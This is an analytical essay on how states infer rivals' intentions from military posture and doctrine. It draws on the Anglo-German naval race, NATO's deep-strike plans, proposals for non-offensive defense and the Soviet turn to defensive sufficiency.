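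Reducible costs help explain why preparations that would not help win a war can still be persuasive. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, received this report shortly before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. Preparing the hospitals would not have changed the outcome of a battle, but it would have reduced the harm of a war to the United States, and it would have been a waste if the United States was bluffing. Khrushchev had also learned that American forces were on a higher alert and that an American journalist had told Soviet agents to expect an attack on Cuba.

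The same logic could apply to reassurance. A government that disbands a division pays now to resettle the soldiers and recovers the money through lower wage bills as long as it stays at peace. An aggressor that meant to rebuild the division would recover much less and would also have to pay for new recruits.

### Gestures too dangerous to make

Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, two theorists of the security dilemma, use this reasoning to argue that peaceful states can sometimes identify one another. Glaser's *Fear Factor* (2024) argues that greedy states and insecure states call for different policies. His earlier article *Realists as Optimists* (1995) argues that cooperation or unilateral restraint can be a state's best option even when it cannot be sure of others. One of his examples is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nearly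 all defenses against each other's missiles. A state hoping to strike first would have wanted such defenses to blunt the retaliation, so it would have given up more by signing than a state that wanted only to deter.

In Kydd's account, states can reassure each other in steps. In a passage that Yoder quotes, two states sign a trade treaty, and the trust they gain from it lets them cooperate on security, which matters more. Models of this problem usually have two kinds of state. A trustworthy state would rather cooperate than take advantage of a partner who cooperates, and an untrustworthy one would rather take advantage. Both do worst if they cooperate and the other side does not. Starting small limits how much a trusting state can lose this way. But it also means that an untrustworthy state gives up less by acting like a trustworthy one, and it may keep the trade treaty because it expects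 a larger gain from breaking the security treaty.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, objects that gestures large enough to convince a rival are often too dangerous to make. A state proves its motives by giving up forces it could use to attack, but those forces often protect it too. If withdrawing the bridging units left a peaceful government exposed to a third country, its loss from the withdrawal might rise from 2 to 6. That would exceed the reward of 5, so the government would keep its bridges at the border, just as an aggressor would.

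Montgomery argues that this problem persists even where defense has the advantage and defensive forces look different from offensive ones, the combination that Jervis called doubly stable. When defense is stronger, aggressors also buy defensive forces, so having them proves little, and a peaceful state must make large concessions to stand out. In the bridging example, an attack that would probably fail might be worth only 1 to an aggressor, which could then give up the attack as easily as if it could bring the bridges back within weeks. Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive forces differ and neither offense nor defense has the advantage. He illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and the arms policies of Gorbachev, who announced large cuts of his own in 1988.

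His condition may be too strict. A state protected by an ocean or a nuclear arsenal can give up some offensive forces even when attack has the advantage, because its survival does not depend on them. If he is right, peaceful states will rarely make convincing gestures, but those gestures will be no less convincing for being rare. Observers should therefore not treat a rival's failure to make one as proof of hostility.

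### Why reassurance is harder than showing resolve

Yoder asks why states seem to find it harder to convince others that they are peaceful than that they are willing to fight. He compares reassurance with coercive bargaining, in which a state wants its rival to think it cares enough about a disputed issue to go to war over it. He gives three reasons why reassurance is harder.

Shifts in power affect how much a state's behavior reveals about its intentions. A hostile state that expects to grow stronger has good reason to behave well until it does, because stronger states might otherwise act to stop its rise. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the international order, but some American observers noted that a China planning to challenge it later would have behaved the same way in order to keep growing. Its cooperation was therefore weak evidence of its intentions, with a likelihood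 ratio close to one. Threats from a rising state are more informative, since a state that is willing to fight now will be more willing once it is stronger.

Honest states also become more vulnerable when they try to reassure others. A government can use the tanks it buys to show that it will defend a province, but one that scraps tanks to show that it is peaceful has fewer of them if a third country attacks. Public promises are also less useful for reassurance, because voters who would punish a leader for backing down from a threat may not mind one who breaks a promise of restraint toward a rival. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs for assurances were weaker than for threats, or absent. Kydd has suggested that leaders could commit themselves by publicly supporting a pacifist ideology, but Yoder replies that this would restrict them in dealing with every other country too. Fearon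 thought that leaders would find it hard to tie their hands over long periods, because governments and circumstances change.

An honest state may also hold back because another country is already paying for what both want. In the late nineteenth century, Britain maintained an open trading system while the United States kept its tariffs high. The British could not easily tell whether the Americans disliked the system or were content to let Britain bear its costs.

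Yoder's remaining reason is doubt about which issue drives a state's behavior. China may want control of the South China Sea for its natural resources, regional military power, or control over shipping, or because it considers the sea part of its national identity. The United States cares little about the islands themselves but a great deal about shipping and the military balance. If China had broad aims, it would have reason to claim narrow ones, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans. In bargaining, by contrast, a state gets better terms by being honest about what it values most. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more believable.

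This doubt can also make a friendly state look hostile. In the nineteenth century, the United States and Britain had several disputes in the Western Hemisphere that mattered far more to the Americans. As American power grew, the disputes ended in America's favor, and the two countries turned out to have largely compatible aims on the issues Britain cared about most. A British official who had inferred America's broader aims from those disputes would have been wrong.

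Yoder thinks reassurance is still possible. One remedy he mentions is for a declining power to maintain limited containment whatever the rising state does. A hostile state then gains less by pretending to be friendly, for the same reason that a reward of 2.5 separates governments better than a reward of 5 when bridges can return within weeks. The drawback is that a friendly rising state also faces containment it did nothing to provoke, and may take it as a sign of hostility.

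### Do small garrisons show commitment?

Troops stationed abroad can help test whether basing conveys commitment. A tripwire force is a contingent too small to stop or even slow an attack, but whose deaths would in theory compel its government to send more troops. Thomas Schelling, an economist who did much to bring game theory into the study of foreign policy, saw the American garrison in West Berlin as a tripwire. If the theory is right, a few hundred soldiers who add little military strength can still show that their government intends to fight.

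Survey evidence gives the tripwire theory little support. In *The tripwire effect*, Musgrave and Ward (2023) used experiments to test whether attacks on troops abroad would create strong public pressure in the United States for further intervention. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors fewer American commitments abroad, describes the results as undermining the logic of tripwires. *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?*, by the same researchers, reports a preliminary survey in which Americans' support for intervening depended most on how they expected the fighting to go and what it would cost. Ward and Musgrave acknowledge that the deaths of American troops might still make it easier for a president to get congressional approval.

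Governments may not intend small garrisons as tripwires. Fearon expected leaders to tie their hands rather than sink costs when they had the choice. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that they usually do the opposite, because tied hands could drag them into the wrong war. He finds that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small contingents to Europe to act as tripwires. Sinking costs makes a commitment more believable and leaves a government free to stay out of a war. That freedom also limits how much a rival can infer from a base.

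Allies may be easier to convince than enemies. In *Tripwires & Free riders*, Jakobsen and Jakobsen (2018) studied data from 1981 to 2014 and found that citizens' willingness to fight for their country dropped significantly once the number of American troops there passed a threshold somewhere between 100 and 500. They think these citizens were probably relying on the United States to defend them. If so, even a small base can convince people in the host country that the United States is committed to their defense. The finding does not show that an enemy would believe in that commitment, and people in these countries may have felt safe for other reasons, such as an alliance treaty.

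Joseph Stalin's decisions about Korea offer some evidence of how an enemy weighs force posture. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the leader of North Korea, asked him to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there, and Kim said there might be 20,000. Stalin refused, partly because those troops would interfere. By April 1950, when he approved the invasion, only a few hundred remained. He told Kim the war must be quick, so that the Americans would not have time to organize a response, although they did intervene within days of the invasion. His questions and instructions suggest that he was thinking mainly about what American troops could do and how soon they could arrive. But the withdrawal may also have made the United States look less committed to the South, and the Soviet Union's first nuclear test and the Communist victory in China, both in the second half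 of 1949, had given him other reasons to take the risk.

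## What posture shows when the weapons are ambiguous

Stalin needed little more than a count of the American troops in Korea to judge whether they could interfere with an invasion. An observer who wants to know why a rival keeps troops somewhere needs other evidence. One way to find it is to work out what an attack would require that a defense would not. The table lists some such features and why a peaceful state might have them too.

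| Feature | What an attacker needs | Why a peaceful state might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Aircraft, missiles or ships that can reach the rival's territory | To hit an invader's supply lines, or to cover a large country |
| Logistics | Fuel, ammunition and repair units that can follow an advancing army | To supply a counterattack, though fixed depots cover most of a defender's needs |
| Bridging and landing units | Enough to carry the main force across | To move among its own rivers and islands |
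| Forward basing | Troops and supplies close to the border | It has little ground to give up, or an ally wants protection at the border |
| Readiness | Many full-strength units on a date the attacker chooses | It fears a surprise attack |
| Training | Practice in crossing rivers, seizing airfields and advancing a long way | It expects to retake lost ground |

The amount of equipment often matters more than the type. In the summer of 1940 Germany had almost no landing craft, so it collected some 2,000 barges, many from the rivers and canals of Western Europe, to carry an army to England. British aircraft photographed them in the Channel ports. A dozen barges in a harbor would have been ordinary traffic, but 2,000 had hardly any plausible use except a landing. The earlier lack of landing craft also suggested that Germany had not planned to invade Britain when the war began, though it gave no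 indication of German plans for Poland.

A sudden change in readiness is more informative than a high level of it. A government that fears a surprise attack must keep many units ready all year, because it does not know when one might come. An attacker chooses the date, so it can save money by leaving units understrength until shortly before the attack.

An attack needs several of these features at once, so a missing feature can be better evidence than all those present. An army with long-range missiles but no supply units for an advance can badly damage its neighbor but can't take and hold a province. Geography also matters. Short range normally counts as a defensive feature, but before the First World War the British Admiralty treated the short range of German battleships as a sign of danger.

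### The German battle fleet

Germany passed navy laws in 1898 and 1900, the second providing for 38 battleships. The government said the fleet would protect German trade and colonies, and should be strong enough that even the greatest sea power would risk its own position by attacking.

In October 1902 Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, told the cabinet that the composition of the new German fleet showed that Germany was preparing for a possible war with Britain. Germany would win or lose a war against France and Russia on land, he argued, and spending on battleships took money from its army. British observers had also noticed that the ships had a short cruising range and cramped crew quarters. Such ships would be little use for protecting colonies in Africa or the Pacific, but they could still fight in the North Sea.

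This was strong evidence of whom Germany was arming against. It was much weaker evidence of what Germany planned to do, because Germany would have built ships for the North Sea whether it wanted to fight Britain or deter it. Where the fleet was based added little evidence, since Germany had almost nowhere to keep a battle fleet except its home ports.

Sir John Fisher, the professional head of the Royal Navy, wrote in 1906 that Germany always kept its whole fleet within a few hours of England. He concluded that Britain must keep a fleet twice as strong within a few hours of Germany. He did not consider what the Germans would infer from such a fleet. Many of them feared that Britain would destroy their fleet in harbor without warning, and Fisher had suggested such an attack to the king.

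The Admiralty was right that the German fleet was aimed at Britain. Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German Navy Office, wrote in a secret memorandum in June 1897 that England was Germany's most dangerous naval enemy. He wanted a fleet that could use its full strength between Heligoland, an island off the German coast, and the Thames. He hoped that a fleet about two-thirds as strong as Britain's would make the British avoid war and give way in colonial disputes. In the late 1890s, German naval officers studied a landing in England but dropped the idea, and their later plans mostly assumed that the Royal Navy would come to the German coast. In December 1912, when the Kaiser discussed an early war with his commanders, Tirpitz asked for an 18-month delay.

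The Admiralty did worse when it tried to infer how fast Germany meant to build. Early in 1909 it had reports that German yards were gathering materials and taking orders ahead of schedule. It warned that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts, the new type of large warship armed mainly with heavy guns, by the spring of 1912, but Germany had nine by then.

Historians still disagree about both governments' motives. Volker Berghahn argued that Tirpitz secretly aimed for a fleet of 60 large ships, replaced automatically every 20 years, so that parliament could not interfere and Britain would have to accept Germany as an equal. Patrick Kelly, a later biographer, gives more weight to Tirpitz's wish to enlarge and protect his own department. On the British side, Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert argue that the naval reforms of 1904 and 1905 owed more to a shortage of money and to the French and Russian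 navies than to Germany. Matthew Seligmann replies that Admiralty planners took the German threat seriously from about 1901, and worried especially that Germany would arm fast passenger liners to attack British trade. If Sumida and Lambert are right, the German fleet's posture at first mattered less to British policy than later accounts suggest.

### Crowe and Sanderson on whether intentions mattered

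Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, argued in *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907) that Britain did not need to know what Germany intended. He thought two explanations fitted the facts. Germany might be aiming at political dominance in Europe and supremacy at sea, which would eventually threaten Britain's existence. Or it might have no such plan and merely be expanding its trade and influence wherever it peacefully could. Under either explanation, he wrote, Germany would be "wise to build as powerful a navy as she can afford." In effect, he was saying that the fleet's likelihood ratio was close to one, meaning that Germany was about as likely to build it under one explanation as under the other.

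German diplomacy was also hard to interpret. If Germany planned to overthrow British power, it should have kept Britain friendly until the fleet was ready, yet it had picked quarrels for 20 years. Crowe considered the possibility that German leaders did not know what they wanted. Germany's assurances of peace did not settle the matter, since governments rarely announce designs on their neighbors, and even an honest assurance might be impossible to keep.

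He concluded that it hardly mattered which explanation was right, because peaceful growth could turn into a bid for dominance at any stage, and even if it never did, Germany might end up just as dangerous. He recommended that Britain accept German shipbuilding but lay down two ships for every German one, stop making one-sided concessions, and resist if Germany harmed British or allied interests.

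Lord Sanderson, who had retired as the Foreign Office's senior official the year before, wrote a reply in February 1907. He thought Germany was a hard bargainer and often unpleasant, but saw less of a plan in its conduct. It had been a great power for only 35 years and felt insecure between France and Russia. He added that the British Empire must look to a foreigner reading British newspapers like a giant sprawled across the globe, with "gouty fingers and toes" that nobody could approach without making it scream. He thought it would be irrational for Germany to want a quarrel with Britain, though it might want better odds if one came. Crowe wrote objections in the margins, and in September 1908 the Foreign Office printed the reply and his comments as a confidential paper.

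Crowe had a good case on shipbuilding, because an island that imported its food could not risk losing control of the sea to anyone. But the rest of his advice depended on Germany's intentions. Refusing concessions is sensible if the other side is a blackmailer, as he suggested Germany was, but it may make a frightened country more dangerous. His argument is also too broad, since it would cover the United States, which was building a large navy in the same years and whose peaceful growth could have turned into a bid for dominance too. Britain gave way to the Americans in several disputes, partly because they were farther away and partly because it judged their intentions differently.

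### Why peaceful states adopt offensive doctrines

Some of the best-known research on military organizations suggests that doctrine is no better evidence of a state's intentions than ships are, even though it concerns how the state would use its forces. Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which compares France, Britain and Germany between the world wars, argues that soldiers tend to prefer offensive doctrines whatever their governments want. They do so partly because an attacker can choose the time and place and follow its own plan, while a defender has to improvise. Offensive operations also justify larger budgets and give officers more independence from civilians. Posen expects civilians to overrule the military mainly when danger is close. In 1937, for example, British ministers began to put fighters ahead of the bombers that the air force preferred.

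Jack Snyder's *The Ideology of the Offensive*, also from 1984, finds a similar bias in the French, German and Russian plans before 1914. Snyder traces it to the general staffs' professional interests and habits of thought as well as to their governments' aims. Stephen Van Evera argues that officers spread an exaggerated faith in attack to politicians and the public, and that this "cult of the offensive" helped turn the crisis of July 1914 into a general war. On his account, an offensive doctrine is dangerous even when the government doesn't want conquest.

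Geography and alliances can also require a state to plan attacks. Israel is so narrow that its army has long planned to fight any war on enemy territory. Before 1914, Russia promised France that it would attack Germany about two weeks after mobilizing, because France could not survive a long wait. The plan was therefore better evidence of what the alliance required than of Russian ambitions.

Suppose that 19 of 20 hostile states have an offensive doctrine, and so do 64 of 80 peaceful ones. Finding an offensive doctrine raises the chance that a rival is hostile only from 20 percent to 23 percent. Finding a defensive doctrine lowers it to 6 percent, because only 1 of the 17 states with defensive doctrines is hostile. If the organizational theories are right, a defensive doctrine is more informative because a government probably had to overrule its officers to get it.

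The theories have exceptions. Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* points out that the French army adopted a defensive doctrine in the interwar years, although an offensive one would have served its interests. On her reading, it did so because its officers believed that conscripts who served for only a year could not carry out an attack. Even a defensive doctrine may therefore be weak evidence of what a government wants.

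### NATO's plans for deep strikes

In the 1980s NATO gave the Soviet Union some reason to suspect its intentions. NATO planners expected a Soviet attack to come in waves and thought they might stop the first but lose to those behind it. In November 1984 the alliance adopted Follow-on Forces Attack, a plan to hit the later waves with aircraft and conventional missiles while they were still on the roads and railways of Eastern Europe. The American army's own 1982 doctrine, AirLand Battle, also called for ground counterattacks into the attacker's rear. Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist, proposed that NATO go further and answer an invasion by invading Eastern Europe, but the alliance did not adopt the idea.

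Soviet writers described these plans as preparations for a surprise attack. Some of this was propaganda, but Soviet commanders did worry about the weapons. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the general staff, said in 1984 that new conventional weapons were coming close to nuclear ones in their effects.

NATO's posture did not fit an invasion, except for the range of its weapons, which on its own gave good grounds for alarm. The alliance wanted enough ammunition for 30 days of fighting, and several members had less. It had fewer divisions in central Europe than the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and in its best-known exercise it practiced bringing American troops across the Atlantic to reinforce West Germany. Its troops were near the border largely because about 30 percent of West Germans lived within 100 kilometers of it, and their government would not agree to a defense that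 began by giving up that ground.

No evidence has emerged since that NATO meant to start a war. The case therefore supports Posen, Snyder and Van Evera, who argue against inferring aims from an offensive doctrine alone. It also suggests that an observer who checked supplies, troop numbers and exercises could have judged NATO's aims correctly. The Soviet Union still had reason to worry, because missiles aimed at moving troops work best if the defender fires them early, which would have given both sides a reason to act quickly in a crisis. Some West German critics proposed forces that could not attack at all.

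### How rivals react to American deployments

RAND, an American research organization that does much of its work for the military, has compared deployments with what rivals did afterwards. It found that wars between states were less likely, but threats and displays of force more likely, where American troops were nearby.

Some types of force seem to deter better than others. *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces* (Frederick, Watts et al., 2020) examined disputes since 1946 and found the clearest signs of deterrence for heavy ground forces, such as tank units, stationed near the ally they were protecting. It found little or none for air and naval forces. Mobile forces may show less commitment because they can leave easily, or their effects may be harder to measure. Light ground forces inside the ally's borders were associated with more disputes short of war, though that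 result depends heavily on Japan.

They also looked at roughly two dozen crises in which the United States rushed forces to the area. Little more than a quarter of these escalated to major clashes or war, compared with about two-thirds of all crises. But the countries that received this help were no more likely to get what they wanted from the crisis. In one case, American troops moved to the Persian Gulf in 1994. Captured Iraqi records suggest that Saddam Hussein's government feared ground forces most, because air strikes alone were unlikely to overthrow it.

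Watts, Rooney and colleagues (2022) studied hostile acts short of war, such as economic pressure, military intimidation and support for proxy forces. Rivals did less of this in regions where American forces had been present continuously. Newly arrived forces were associated with more pressure on the host country. Exercises and other military activities were associated with a small overall increase in hostile acts, though this varied with distance. Exercises in Eastern Europe or the former Soviet Union were associated with a higher risk of Russian-backed proxy wars, while those in Western Europe were associated with a lower one.

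These are correlations, and the United States does not choose its bases at random. If it sends new troops to countries that are already in danger, pressure on those countries may rise whether or not the troops provoke it. Watts and colleagues also found that Russian reactions often came long after the deployment, which makes cause and effect hard to establish. The studies measure what rivals did, so they offer only indirect evidence of what rivals believed about American intentions.

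*Anticipating Chinese Reactions to U.S. Posture Enhancements* (Gunness, Frederick and colleagues, 2022) reports that China assumes most American military activity in the region is hostile. An observer who begins with that assumption will learn little from posture. The defensive doctrine in the earlier example lowered an estimate of hostility from 20 percent to 6 percent, but it would lower an estimate of 95 percent only to 83 percent.

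Chinese leaders still distinguish between deployments. Gunness and colleagues think weapons that could strike China's command systems are the riskiest, especially if they threaten its nuclear forces or the survival of its government. Sensors that help neighboring states detect Chinese forces in disputed areas probably offer the best mix of deterrence and low risk. Both judgments are about what the equipment could do to China, regardless of what Washington intends.

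The strength of China's response is also a poor guide to how worried it is. Beijing considers its leverage over the host country and how far a dispute might escalate, so it may respond mildly to a base that alarms it. It may react more seriously years later, through the forces it decides to build.

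## Forces designed to defend but not to attack

The West German critics who wanted an army that could not attack belonged to a wider movement for non-offensive defense. Its supporters wanted states to build forces that could stop an invasion but could not seize and hold foreign territory. They expected neighbors to see that such a state had given up the means of conquest and to have less reason to arm against it. The idea came from European peace research in the 1970s and spread during the dispute over new American nuclear missiles in the early 1980s. *Alternative Defence*, a chapter in a book on the West German army, notes that the proposals were most numerous in West Germany, where opposition to the missiles was strongest.

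Supporters often described their goal as "structural inability to attack". A force meets this criterion if its equipment, supplies, organization and training would make an invasion fail even if its government ordered one. Bjørn Møller, a Danish researcher and one of the movement's main theorists, applied the criterion to whole armies, not to single weapons, and treated it as a matter of degree. Whether a force meets the criterion also depends on the neighbor, since Vietnam could invade Cambodia but not China.

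### How two rivals could both be safe

Anders Boserup, another Danish theorist, argued that two rivals are both safe if each is stronger in defense than the other is in attack:

defense of A > attack of B, and defense of B > attack of A

Suppose two equal armies are each worth 100 when defending and 120 when attacking by surprise. Whichever strikes first will win. If both replace half their tanks with mines and anti-tank missiles, each might be worth 110 in defense and 50 in attack, and neither could win by striking first. Two states can also be safe from each other with unequal armies, as when one is worth 200 in defense and 80 in attack and the other is worth 100 and 60. Møller therefore criticized arms talks that aimed at equal numbers.

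This design works only if an army can give up offensive strength without weakening its defense. Møller thought most could. Defenders can prepare positions, scatter their supplies in depots and train on the ground where they expect to fight. They can also save the money an invader would spend on long-range transport. He cited the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break through, but accepted that it applies only to single engagements and fails when the attacker achieves surprise.

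In Jervis's terms, the movement wanted governments to choose forces that would create the doubly stable world. Such a choice could be a costly signal. It would also make a rival's intentions less important, since a government that wanted its neighbor's land would lack the army to take it. A poor state may have a light army only because it cannot afford tanks. Its army reveals little about its aims, but its neighbors are as safe from invasion as if it had chosen not to buy them.

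### Afheldt's network of light infantry

Horst Afheldt, who worked at a Max Planck research institute near Munich, published his design in 1976. He began with the theory of nuclear deterrence, in which both sides are safer when neither has a reason to strike first. He concluded that a conventional army should pose no threat to its rival and offer no target worth destroying early in a war.

West Germany would replace its armored divisions with small teams of light infantry spread across the whole country. Each team would stay in an area it knew well, hide in prepared positions and fire anti-tank missiles at passing vehicles, with support from rockets farther back. An invader would have no front line to break and no large formation to surround or bomb, and would keep losing vehicles as he advanced.

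These teams could not conquer territory, because they would have no tanks, few vehicles and no training in long advances, and their knowledge of the local woods and roads would be useless abroad. To build an invading army, West Germany would have to buy armor and train crews, commanders and supply troops, which would probably take several years. Germany formed its first three tank divisions in October 1935 and attacked Poland almost four years later, after rapid rearmament. An observer who saw West Germany adopt Afheldt's network could therefore conclude that it did not plan to seize territory in the next few years. Soviet observers would still have had to consider the American and British tanks stationed in West Germany.

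### The spider and the web

Light infantry can delay a tank column but has trouble driving it back. The Study Group on Alternative Security Policy, a European group of soldiers, politicians and researchers, therefore included a limited armored force in its defense plan. *The spiderweb defense* (Grin and Unterseher, 1988) describes the plan as a "web" of infantry that slows an invader and a "spider" of mobile troops that attacks the invader inside the web. The web would consist of 450 West German battalions with about 300,000 soldiers. The mobile force would have 150 battalions, 70 of them West German and the rest allied, and would number about 200,000 including its artillery and supply troops.

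*After Conventional Cuts* (Conetta and Knight, 1990) describes a strip of mines and sensors 14 kilometers deep along the border, with a defensive web up to 72 kilometers deep behind it. Regular troops would hold the front half of the web. The rear half would have twice as many battalions, and three-quarters of their soldiers would be local reservists who could take up their positions within a day of mobilization.

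An invader would first lose vehicles to mines and artillery. Farther in, the web infantry would report his movements, block roads and force his columns into narrow passages. Mobile battalions would make short attacks on their flanks until the columns slowed down, then surround them.

The web would also provide the mobile battalions with supplies from hidden depots, communications over buried lines and information on where the enemy was. Grin and Unterseher argue that the mobile battalions could not operate outside the web and that the design is therefore clearly defensive. Their argument is plausible for a long campaign but less so for a short advance to a nearby city.

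An observer could not tell from the number of tanks alone whether the force could attack. The plan allowed for 2,350 tanks, including those of the allies. The Warsaw Pact had many times more, but Germany invaded France in 1940 with roughly 2,350. The observer would need to know whether the mobile battalions had enough trucks, fuel and mobile air defenses to fight abroad. A government could requisition civilian trucks within weeks, much as Germany collected barges in 1940. It would need longer to acquire air defenses that can move with an army and to train staffs to direct a long advance. Converting the force might take several months to a year or more.

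### Armor behind a belt

Albrecht von Müller, a West German researcher, proposed putting the tanks behind the infantry instead of among them. In his design, 40,000 regulars and 80,000 reservists would hold a belt 25 kilometers deep. In front of the belt, drones, other weapons and sensors would cover a zone reaching up to 50 kilometers into East Germany. NATO's heavy armored units would wait behind the belt to destroy any force that got through. These units would be more dispersed than NATO's existing ones, but nearly as numerous.

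Conetta and Knight, who preferred the spider and web model, objected that a thin belt of infantry in front of ordinary armored units would not reassure anyone who feared a NATO attack. They were right, because the tanks would keep their own supply units and could drive through the belt. In a crisis, moving the tanks toward the border to defend it would also look like preparation for an attack. Møller saw the same danger in proposals to withdraw tanks from border areas. Mobilizing the infantry in the web would be less alarming, since it could hardly move.

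Møller also described a simpler approach, in which an otherwise ordinary army goes without one thing that an invasion requires, such as river-crossing equipment. How much this reassures a neighbor depends on the reversal time, as with the bridging units in the earlier example. The times in the table are rough estimates based on what each force would have to buy and practice. No government has built any of these designs in full, so nobody has tested them.

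| Design | What an invasion would still require | What an observer could conclude | Time to convert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afheldt's network | Tanks, transport, and crews and staffs trained to advance | The state does not plan to seize territory in the next few years | Several years |
| Spider and web | Supply units, mobile air defenses and practice in fighting outside the web | The state does not plan a large invasion soon, if these are really missing | Several months to a year or more |
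| Armor behind a belt | Very little | Hardly more than from an ordinary army | Days or weeks |
| Ordinary army without bridging equipment | Bridges and engineers | The state does not plan to cross a major river soon | Months, or less if it can buy or borrow bridges |

### Retaking lost ground

West German officials mostly rejected the early designs. According to Magenheimer, Stratmann and Lutz (1984), in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*, the plans of Afheldt and of Jochen Löser, a retired general, accepted considerable losses of ground from the start. Retaking that ground would have required large attacks through the narrow, densely populated land between the East German border and the Rhine.

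The study group answered that its force would stop the invader early, calculating that the 600 battalions could defeat any likely Warsaw Pact attack within 35 to 45 kilometers of the border. The evidence for this was thin. In one computer simulation, web infantry without mobile units wore down three Soviet regiments before they had advanced 80 kilometers. In another, a mobile unit with artillery support but no web did so within 20 kilometers. Neither simulation combined the web with mobile units, although the design depends on their working together.

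Møller conceded that a state would need substantial offensive forces to liberate territory an invader already held, because the invader would by then have some of the advantages of defense. Ukraine faced this problem in 2023, when its attempt to retake land in the south stalled in Russian minefields. An army that could break through such defenses could probably also invade a neighbor. A state that adopts a non-offensive defense therefore accepts that it may not recover territory it loses in the first days of a war.

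Such a defense also threatens an attacker only with failure, since it cannot carry the war into his country. Flanagan's *Nonoffensive defense is overrated* questioned whether this threat would be a credible deterrent. Grin and Unterseher replied that a NATO counteroffensive into Eastern Europe would risk nuclear retaliation, and that an aggressor who sees that a quick victory is impossible has no good option for attacking. Their reply holds only if the aggressor believes the defense will work, and he might doubt a design that no army had ever used.

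### Breaking through by concentration

Critics also argued that an attacker could mass artillery against one part of a static network and open a corridor for tanks. Conetta and Knight estimated how much ammunition this would take. According to Soviet tables, 100 tons of shells would cause 3 percent casualties in a standard battalion dug in over 7 square kilometers. A web battalion near the border would spread over 144 square kilometers, about 20 times the area. If casualties fell in proportion, 100 tons would cause about 0.15 percent. To be cautious, they assumed 0.7 percent.

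At that rate, it would take nearly 4,300 tons of artillery ammunition to inflict 30 percent casualties on a battalion, the level at which a unit normally counts as neutralized. Conetta and Knight thought that scattered teams could keep fighting until they had lost half their soldiers, which would take more than 7,000 tons. Three such battalions would hold a corridor 12 kilometers wide and 36 kilometers deep. Clearing it would take more than 21,000 tons, or most of the artillery ammunition available to a Soviet army.

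Instead of killing half the defenders, the attacker could use a barrage to keep them under cover until his own infantry reached them. Conetta and Knight considered this a more feasible way to defeat an area defense, and cited a Dutch defense ministry study finding that such attacks could severely weaken defenses built around anti-tank weapons. They argued, though, that the web infantry could stay hidden until the barrage had passed and then direct artillery at the attacking infantry while mobile battalions closed the gap. Afheldt's original network had no mobile battalions. In 1983 he proposed a transitional version with some armor, which would have made it stronger against a breakthrough but less reassuring to the Soviet Union.

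### Helping allies

An army that cannot fight abroad cannot rescue an ally. In September 1939 the French army, which had prepared mainly to defend France, advanced only a few kilometers into Germany while Poland was defeated. International peacekeeping and enforcement raise the same difficulty, which Møller's *UN Military Demands and Non-Offensive Defense* presents as a dilemma.

Møller's solution was to divide the means of attack among several states. One might contribute aircraft carriers to a joint force, another fighter-bombers and a third transport, so that they could act together but none could invade a neighbor alone. The spider and web similarly relied on allies for 80 of its 150 mobile battalions. But any member of such a group could prevent a rescue by withholding its part. The arrangement would also do little to reassure a state outside the group, because the members could still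 attack it together.

### A shield for bombers and missiles

A state that is safe from invasion may be more willing to threaten others. With a strong defensive army, it could bomb a neighbor or threaten it with missiles without fearing that the neighbor would invade in response. In 1936, the German foreign minister hoped that fortifications would have a similar effect.

Møller replied that aircraft and missiles cannot take or hold ground. In his view, a fortified barrier remained strictly defensive even with long-range strike weapons behind it, as long as the state had no mobile army to follow up the strikes. He acknowledged that air power can greatly strengthen an army's attack, as it did for Israel in 1967. The study group went further and excluded aircraft designed for deep strikes.

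Møller's reply is consistent with his definition, but it would not reassure a neighbor whose cities were within range. A government can force concessions by bombing or threatening to bomb, without occupying land. An observer who finds that a rival's army cannot invade should still examine the rival's aircraft and missiles before concluding that its aims are peaceful. The same caution applies to Soviet leaders' adoption of related ideas in 1986 and 1987, because the Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal.

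## The Soviet turn to defensive sufficiency and how it was read

For most of the Cold War, the Soviet Union called its military doctrine defensive while keeping an army in Eastern Europe arranged for a rapid attack. Kramer's *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance* describes the Warsaw Pact's strategy as a blitzkrieg-style assault on NATO positions in Western Europe. In 2005, Poland released a map from a 1979 exercise that shows Pact armies reaching the Rhine within a week. The exercise began with a NATO nuclear attack, so its planners could regard the whole campaign as defensive.

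What the Soviets meant by "doctrine" explains part of the contradiction. According to the CIA's *Trends and Developments in Warsaw Pact Theater Forces and Doctrine* (1989), a declassified National Intelligence Estimate, Soviet military doctrine had two parts. The political leadership was responsible for the part on the political setting of a war, and the general staff was mainly responsible for the part on how to fight it. Soviet leaders could therefore sincerely promise never to start a war while their officers trained to answer any attack by advancing across West Germany, and NATO could observe only the training.

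Soviet officers favored the offensive partly because of 1941. The Red Army's 1936 field regulations devoted about 20 of their 300 pages to defense, and its commanders expected to carry any war quickly onto the enemy's land. When Germany invaded in June 1941, the army was badly prepared to hold its ground, and by December the Germans were close to Moscow. After the war, most Soviet commanders concluded that they must never again let an enemy strike first and fight on Soviet soil, though they could instead have concluded that the army should have studied defense.

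The forward divisions also helped to keep Communist governments in power. Soviet troops crushed a revolution in Hungary in 1956, and the Soviet Union and several allies invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. Kramer points out that a strategy of rapid attack preserved the means to intervene in allied countries. Michael MccGwire, a former British naval intelligence officer, offered another explanation. He argued that even if Soviet planners hoped a world war would never come, they needed an attacking army so that they could seize Western Europe in such a war and prevent the United States from using it as a base.

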